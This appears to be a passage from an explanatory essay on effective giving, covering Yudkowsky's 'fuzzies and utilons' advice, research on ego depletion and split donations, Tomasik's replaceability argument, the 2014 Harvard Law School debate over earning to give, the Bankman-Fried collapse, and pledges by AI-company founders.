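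Caviola and Greene later built a donation website, Giving Multiplier, which adds more matching money when a larger share of the donation goes to the effective charity. The typical donor gave that charity 60% of their donation. Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) reported that the site had raised $2.3 million in two years. There was no control group, and people who visit such a site are probably more open than most to giving this way. Still, 73% of donors said they had never heard of the effective charity they supported.

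Three days after Yudkowsky's post, Tomasik (2009) wrote in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"* that he expected splitting donations to appeal to people like himself. He argued that giving 95% to the highest-value causes and 5% to help you can see is nearly as good as giving 100% to those causes, and much easier to live with. He was drawn to projects that each had less than one chance in a thousand of making any difference, but he also wanted to know that he had reduced at least some suffering. He thought that ordinary donors who say they want to diversify are protecting their good feelings in case one cause fails.

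Fairness is another possible motive. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a replication report, describes earlier experiments by Baron and Szymanska in which people gave money to a charity they knew to be less efficient. It reports that the division people thought was right differed from the one they thought was most efficient. Utilons depend on the chooser's own values, so if donors really value fairness, a fair split produces utilons for them. In that case, it would be a mistake to count the less efficient half of the gift as a purchase of good feelings.

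Yudkowsky doubted that donors treat all their money as one pot. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, another post in the same series, he considers the objection that a dollar spent on one cause can't be spent on another. He replies that dollars "come out of different mental accounts" and that parting with them takes more willpower in some circumstances than in others. He adds that hearing about another cause may even increase the total that people give.

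If, as this concession allows, the billionaire's $10,000 would otherwise have gone on a holiday, the cheque to the student takes nothing from the best charity, which then needs no 20-to-1 rule to protect it. The concession also supports the commenters who objected to the burrito test's single budget. But Caviola and Greene's results don't support the hope of larger totals. People gave about as much overall when they could give only to their favourite charity as when they could also give to the effective one, so the effective charity's gain came out of the favourite's share. They were dividing a possible windfall, though, and people may treat wages differently.

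### Whether good deeds restore willpower

The 5% overhead is supposed to be worthwhile because it keeps the giver going. When Yudkowsky wrote, many psychologists believed that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, an effect they call ego depletion. An early review of 198 comparisons found a medium-sized effect. But *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts that when other researchers corrected those results for journals' preference for positive findings, the effect vanished and even reversed slightly. A large replication across many laboratories also found no effect.

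Whether ego depletion exists is still unsettled. *Do exhausted primary school students cheat more?* cites a review that found the criticisms serious but not conclusive, and Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that a later multi-site test doesn't settle the question. Another theory holds that only people who believe willpower is limited run out of it. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, call the evidence for this theory "weak at best".

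None of these experiments tested whether a good deed restores willpower, and it would be odd to rely on that effect when it is in doubt whether willpower gets used up at all. Yudkowsky claimed only that his errand worked for him, and it may have, since a stranger's thanks can cheer a person up whether or not willpower runs out.

A good deed might also weaken the motivation to do more. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to feel, after doing something good, that one has earned the right to do less. Suppose the billionaire has $210,000 to give and spends $10,000 on fuzzies and $200,000 on results. Buying the fuzzies improves results only if he would otherwise have sent the best charity less than $200,000. That amount is just under 5% less than the full $210,000, so even a small boost to his motivation would be enough. But if helping the student leaves him feeling that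 he has done his part, and he sends the best charity $150,000, it gets $60,000 less than if he had given it everything.

### Commitment, local help and signalling

If volunteering leads people to give more money, as one LessWrong reader claimed, the lawyer's shift produces results and shouldn't count as fuzzies. Yudkowsky could accept this and ask how much more they give. On the earlier figures of $100 and $20 an hour, each hour of the shift would have to lead the lawyer to give an extra $80 to make up for the donation he didn't make.

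Volunteering might well lead people to give more money, but the evidence is mixed. Brown and colleagues list two survey studies in which gifts of time and money rise together and another in which one replaces the other. Where they rise together, the reason may be that generous people give more of both. When Lilley and Slonim made donating money more attractive by doubling the match, students gave more money and slightly less time, which suggests that the two partly compete within a single session. But a single session is little evidence of how volunteering at a soup kitchen every Saturday for a year would affect someone.

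The same reply applies to the banker in Discover, whose shift leads to a political donation. A first visit to a soup kitchen could change how someone thinks about poverty, but a fiftieth is much less likely to. The chance of such a change is a reason to go once or twice, but a poor reason to go every week.

Other readers dislike the word "fuzzies". One with a background in nonprofit fundraising objected that it implies that gifts to churches, community groups and local kitchens are a way of keeping donors interested until they fund something important. The reader argued that this undervalues the help and makes people defensive. If everyone followed the advice strictly, many communities would also lose organisations they rely on.

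Yudkowsky's scheme can accommodate some of this. He insists that the fuzzy act must really help, and a woman who stays in college has gained a lot. Someone who cares especially about their own town can assign more utilons to local help. And if donors abandoned the local kitchen, each dollar it received would do more good, so a careful giver would at some point donate to it again. But the label would still be just as insulting to a volunteer who has spent ten years running a food bank.

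Some critics go further and say that ignoring the person in front of you damages your integrity, because it cuts you off from the part of yourself that responds to suffering. Defenders of effective altruism answer that the only value at stake is helping people, and that a visible person merely stirs stronger emotions. Yudkowsky's position is somewhere between the two. He knocked on the door partly because he didn't trust himself to remain "an altruist only in theory".

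People who suspect that most giving is for show are right that reputation matters. Lilley and Slonim cite research showing that concern for image motivates volunteer firefighters, and that people work harder for charity when others can see it. But showing off to others can't explain why the Texas students preferred to give time, because nobody receiving the envelope could tell which kind of gift was inside. The students may still have wanted to impress themselves.

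If status is part of the motive, Yudkowsky's answer is to buy it separately too, and this looks like the weakest part of his advice. In one of Caviola and Greene's studies, 394 people judged three imaginary donors. They saw the donor who gave only to an effective charity as less warm, and the donor who gave only to a personal favourite as less competent. The donor who split the gift did well on both. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* similarly reports that people think better of a helper who divides a gift among everyone who asks than of one who picks a single recipient. A donor can apparently get some status from the same donation that buys the fuzzies and the utilons. The billionaire's X-Prize donation, by contrast, impresses his friends only as long as they don't know he made it for status.

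## From an extra hour to a whole career: earning to give

Yudkowsky's parable is only about how a lawyer who already has a job should spend one more hour. Earning to give means choosing or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, so a student who is considering it has to decide how to spend a 40-year career. Besides comparing her wage with the price of help at a soup kitchen, she needs to know what she would achieve in the career she would otherwise choose, who would do each job if she didn't, and whether charities could find people to hire with her money.

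### If Alice doesn't take the job

Tomasik (2006), in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, imagines that Alice beats ten other applicants for a job at an advocacy group. She feels good about her work, but forgets that the runner-up would have done much of it in her place. According to this idea, called replaceability, the good you do by taking a job is only what you add beyond what the person who would otherwise have had it would have done.

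Suppose Alice would do 1 unit of good a year in the job, the runner-up 0.8 and the third choice 0.7, and each employee costs the group $40,000 a year. If Alice works at a corporation instead and donates $40,000 a year, the group can hire both of the others, who together would do 1.5 units of good a year.

| Situation | Good done if Alice takes the job | Good done if Alice donates $40,000 a year |
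|---|---|---|
| Two other good applicants | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| One other good applicant | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| No other good applicant | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two others, but Alice is three times as good | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Donating is better only in the first row, where the group is short of money and Alice is not exceptional. The table also assumes that the people hired would otherwise have done nothing useful. Tomasik gives a counterexample. A charity pays Bob $40,000 to do work worth 1.3 units of good. He would otherwise have done work worth 1.0 at another charity, which now hires Chris to do work worth 0.6. The $40,000 therefore buys 0.9 units of good, not 1.3. If an employee could have earned enough elsewhere to donate $75,000, hiring them costs the cause that much on top of their salary.

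Charity jobs aren't perfectly replaceable either. The runner-up for Alice's job may get a job at a similar charity and push out someone weaker, who pushes out someone weaker still. Alice's contribution is then the gap between her and the last person in the chain, which is bigger than the gap between her and the runner-up. Extra applicants can also lower wages enough for charities to hire more people. In *Making Money Making Change*, Tomasik (2014) said he had become less sure that jobs were as replaceable as he had suggested, but he still thought that people in low-level nonprofit jobs who could earn a lot in harmless industries should probably do so.

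The EA Forum's *Earning to give* cites a 2014 article on replaceability by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. The entry proposes checking whether someone in a lucrative career could pay for at least one nonprofit worker as competent as themselves, and holds that they often could. But that answer doesn't help much if the cause has money and can't find workers. Tomasik's rule is to earn when good charities lack money, work directly when they lack people, and go by comparative advantage when the two needs are roughly in balance.

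Since one high earner can support several workers, he expected most altruists to do something other than earning to give. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expected effective altruism to run short of people before money. In 2015 Tomasik wasn't sure he agreed, because most of the organisations he supported were still short of money.

### Who had the idea first

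People recommended earning to give long before Yudkowsky told his parable. *Earning to give*, an article by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, traces the idea to John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who told people to gain, save and give all they could. It also mentions Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile management to support Karl Marx. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who has donated up to half his income, collected later examples in *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). In 1996 the philosopher Peter Unger argued that a senior professor of corporate law could leave for a top firm and give most of the pay to save children's lives. Unger thought it seriously wrong for many academic lawyers not to do this.

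Tomasik had a similar idea in high school, where his club sold pizza for charity. A sale took at least five to seven hours of people's time and brought in about $150. A friend's father earned about $100 an hour, and Tomasik wondered why they didn't just ask him to donate an hour and a half's pay. He began researching well-paid careers in 2005 and published his essay in 2006, three years before Yudkowsky's post, so the parable can't have been its source. The current version quotes the parable because Tomasik kept revising the essay. He credits the philosopher Peter Singer and the vegan activist Jack Norris with helping him see what money could do.

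In *Efficient Charity*, Scott Alexander (2010), another LessWrong writer, describes a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and takes an hour off to pick up litter on a beach, when the same money could hire a hundred people at $10 an hour. He then applies the argument to a whole career, saying the same goes for someone who works at a nonprofit instead of going to law school, "Unless it's one HELL of a nonprofit." Alexander was writing on the same site less than two years after Yudkowsky, so he may well have had the parable in mind, but he doesn't mention Yudkowsky or otherwise show the connection in the essay.

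Kaufman quoted the parable in March 2011 in *Donate Money, Not Time or Stuff*, a post about volunteering that doesn't tell anyone to change jobs. 80,000 Hours began promoting the career version of the idea the same year under the name "professional philanthropy". Kaufman found the name misleading and asked for alternatives in 2012, and Tomasik suggested "earning to give". The 80,000 Hours article now uses the example of a volunteering lawyer, with the same figures as Alexander's, so the example probably comes from him, although the article credits nobody.

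Yudkowsky's influence is documented for Kaufman's advice on volunteering and plausible for Alexander, but not for MacAskill or the founding of 80,000 Hours. Tomasik describes earning to give as comparative advantage plus the observation that jobs are somewhat replaceable, and the parable contains only comparative advantage.

### The Harvard lawyers

In September 2014 Bill Barlow, a second-year student at Harvard Law School, argued in the Harvard Law Record's *Want to Save the World?* that students who want to do good should join a big corporate firm and donate 25% of their after-tax pay. He estimated that a first-year corporate lawyer takes home $100,000 and so could give $25,000. That would treat 25,000 children for worms, he wrote, or buy over 3,000 mosquito nets and save 150 lives a year. He mocked people who chose other legal careers for settling for "warm fuzzies".

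Sima Atri, a fellow student, answered in *In Response to "Want to Save the World?"* that working with marginalised people mostly made her angry, not warm and fuzzy. She bet that almost nobody entering corporate law would give away 30% of their income. Even if they did, she wrote, charity wouldn't fix inequality built into the system, and the firms do harm. She pointed out that Barlow's firm had represented JPMorgan Chase, which in her account backed thousands of predatory loans. Barlow replied that the question was mathematical, and that she was weighing 150 lives against a good nobody could define.

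Elie Mystal, writing on the legal news site Above the Law, called Barlow's proposal "pretty stupid". He didn't believe any associate with rent and student loans would give away a quarter of their salary. He also thought people who hand out mosquito nets do more than people who pay for them. ABA Journal's *How to do the most good?* quotes him on making a difference: "You can't buy it. You can only work at it."

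Kaufman replied to both critics in *Lawyering to Give* (2014). He argued that they were picturing the people who already go into corporate law, while Barlow was addressing people who want to do as much good as possible. Such people give up a lot of money whichever job they choose, as Barlow's own salary estimates show:

| Job | Kept after tax | Donated or never earned |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate law, donating 25% | $75,000 | $25,000 |
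| Government | $39,500 | $60,500 |
| Public interest law | $32,500 | $67,500 |
| Academia | $26,000 | $74,000 |

Kaufman is right that anyone who could live on a government salary could afford to donate $25,000 from a corporate one, but donating may still be harder than taking the lower salary. The government lawyer gives up the money once, by taking the job, while the corporate lawyer has to give it up again every year. The salary estimates are also doubtful. One of Barlow's readers wrote that government lawyers in New York start at $65,377 before tax, not the $50,790 Barlow used, and that good law schools repay the loans of graduates in public service.

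Kaufman thought Barlow had made saving a life look far too cheap. At a more likely $2,500 per life, $25,000 a year saves ten people, not 150. In a 2022 radio interview he used $5,000 per life, which would reduce the number to five. But someone willing to live on an academic's pay could donate $74,000 from a corporate salary and save about 30 people at $2,500 each, or 15 at $5,000.

Barlow's larger mistake was treating every other lawyer's work as worthless. One critic, a corporate lawyer who also donated 25%, asked him to put a value on saving 20 families from eviction in a year. Kaufman conceded that Barlow had been too dismissive, and that a big improvement to the legal process might be worth more than ten lives a year. A fair test for a student choosing public interest law is whether she would do more good, beyond what her replacement would do, than the donations she could have made. Often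 she would not if she handled routine cases in a job with many good applicants, but she quite possibly would if she had a real chance of changing how courts treat thousands of tenants.

Mystal's remark about mosquito nets is the weakest part of his reply. Kaufman answered that the effect on the people who need help is what matters, so the donor should pay a local organisation to distribute nets if that protects more of them. According to the ABA Journal, Paul Horwitz, who also defended Barlow, proposed that big firms give up most of their free legal work, except where they are highly qualified for it, and pay more qualified lawyers to do it instead. His proposal is much closer to the soup kitchen example, because a merger specialist struggling through an asylum case may, like Yudkowsky's lawyer, do more good by paying someone else to do the work.

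### Let the bankers donate

The next day a Harvard civil rights journal published *Saving the World Through Simple Mathematics* (2014), which used Yudkowsky's own economics against earning to give. It argues that if donations are what matters, Harvard law students made a mistake by enrolling. Three years of law school leave the writer with about $240,000 of debt, while a junior associate at Goldman Sachs with no postgraduate degree takes home about $87,000 a year. At Barlow's donation rate of 25%, charity loses $60,000 to the debt and $65,000 that the student could have donated from a salary during those three years. A corporate lawyer donating $25,000 a year would need five years to make up the $125,000.

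The gap widens at the top, where the essay puts average pay at $14 million for Goldman executives and $4.8 million for partners at the best-paying law firm. But only lawyers are legally allowed to represent others in court. *Saving the World Through Simple Mathematics* concludes that bankers should specialise in donating and lawyers in legal work.

This is a good argument against going to law school in order to donate. It is less useful to someone who has already graduated, because the tuition is gone whatever they do next. The proposed division of labour also works only if the bankers donate. If a legal aid office needs $40,000 to hire another lawyer, a corporate lawyer who gives that amount helps more than a banker who could give it but doesn't. A group with a shared aim can use comparative advantage to divide its work, but a lawyer who can't direct any bankers has to compare her own two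 options.

Lawyers also differ from one another, so Barlow's advice might suit some and be useless to others. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Lawyering to Give*, an asylum lawyer wrote that most colleagues would fail in commercial law because they wouldn't find the work interesting enough and lacked the social skills for it. A commercial litigator who had moved from public interest work found the skills very similar, and said of donating that "it's just not that hard".

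### Harm, drift and institutions

Atri's complaint about harm is harder to answer than her bet about donations. Kaufman tried to answer it with a calculation, starting from about 390,000 private-sector lawyers in the United States. If the average one did enough harm to cancel out ten lives saved, together they would cause 3.9 million deaths a year. Kaufman called that 14% of deaths worldwide, but about 55 million people die each year, so it is closer to 7%, which is still far too high to be believable.

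The calculation covers only the average lawyer, however, and may not apply to the lawyer who had just got an oil company off on a technicality. Another lawyer would have taken the case, but might have lost it. Clients pay the highest fees to lawyers they expect to win cases that others would lose. If the clients are right, the best-paid lawyers are among the hardest to replace, and less of the harm would have happened without them. Tomasik thought that replaceability excused working for a slightly harmful employer but not joining the worst industries. 80,000 Hours is stricter, advising against taking a harmful job to fund donations even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm. It tells readers who think they are the exception that they almost certainly aren't.

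Another risk is that people's values drift. A former investment banker commenting on Kaufman's post warned that the choices clients ask for can wear down a person's morals, particularly near the top of a firm. Even a modest yearly risk adds up over a career. If someone who plans to donate for 30 years has a 5% chance each year of giving up for good, they will donate for just under 16 years on average. 80,000 Hours recommends public pledges and friends who also give, and says it has seen many people keep to their plans over ten years, though it doesn't say what share did. Tomasik suggests a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor a tax deduction now and commits the money to charity. Activists can lose their ideals too, but an activist who quits has already done some of the work, while an investor who planned to donate at 60 may have given nothing.

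A third contributor to the Harvard Law Record argued that corporate lawyers can buy inhalers for children who live beside a coal plant but will spend their working lives defending the plant. On this view, poor people need more power, and donations don't give them any. 80,000 Hours replies that donors can pay for research or political campaigns. A donor could also pay the lawyer who sues the plant. That would help if the plant's opponents lack money for salaries, but not if they lack good lawyers, a problem that Alice's case also raises.

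One of Barlow's readers argued that without lawyers of their own, poor people would live "at the whim of philanthropists", a problem that donations solve less easily. A tenant who wins a right in court can use it again next year without asking a donor. Someone who values that independence has a reason to prefer legal work even when it helps fewer people, although they could also support such work by funding legal aid.

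### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours used to feature him as an example. FTX went bankrupt and billions of dollars of customers' money went missing. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* notes that he was convicted of fraud and that the effective altruism movement is still recovering. He had donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career, and FTX later funded its parent group. The organisation says it felt "betrayed and shaken", and ashamed of having promoted him.

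His case shows that a promise to donate is no evidence of good character, and that charities can easily be too trusting of a donor who shares their ideas. The charities' gains may also rest on losses to people who never agreed to take part. But the case doesn't show that earning to give makes people dishonest. One fraud can't establish how common fraud is among people who earn to give, plenty of people commit fraud with no charitable plans, and it is hard to tell how far he believed his own account of his motives. The case also has little bearing on a nurse or an accountant who donates a fifth of their pay.

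It also weakens the case for trying to get extremely rich. A one-in-a-thousand chance of donating $10 billion has the same expected value as a certain $10 million, but that calculation leaves out the harm someone might do to protect a fortune, which grows with the fortune. 80,000 Hours now says it is unsure how much to recommend this path. It advises people who take it to find advisers willing to confront them, set up good corporate governance and let others help decide where the money goes.

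### Advice and money in 2026

80,000 Hours first published its article on earning to give in 2014 and last updated it in March 2023. It no longer considers earning to give the best choice for most people, but thinks some should have it on their shortlist. By its definition, the job must be neutral or good for the world, and donors typically give 20–50% of their salary. It suggests estimating how much good you could do by donating and comparing other careers with that. People who don't want to change jobs can pledge 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation MacAskill co-founded. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical graduate who gave that much to the Against Malaria Foundation could save about 40 lives over a career.

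Two of the idea's best-known advocates have since left their high-paying jobs. Tomasik worked at Microsoft for four years, then returned to research because he had too much to learn about where donations do good. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million over 13 years, but in 2022 he left Google to work on detecting pandemics early. They still donate, though much less, and expect to do most of their good through their work.

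Much larger sums may be coming from AI companies. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the 80% giving pledge by the founders of the AI company Anthropic at $112 billion, but stresses that they can withdraw it and that its value depends on the share price. The company also matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, so a $1,000 donation can send $4,000 to charity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, writes that charities, including some for wild animals, are already talking to possible donors at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

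Not all of this is earning to give, since many of these people may have chosen their jobs for the work itself and become rich from it. The objection about harmful jobs also applies to them. Tomasik wrote that the direct effects of some companies, including military ones and those that speed up AI, might significantly reduce the good done by an employee's donations. For a particular AI company, that depends on whether its work makes AI more or less dangerous, which people inside and outside these companies dispute.

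For an ordinary donor, the new money could change the answer to Tomasik's question about what a cause lacks. If a few shareholders can pay for every good project in a small field, another $25,000 a year will add little there, but another capable employee may add a lot. Fields that the new donors ignore will still need the $25,000. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the organisations whether they would rather have you on the staff or $30,000 a year.
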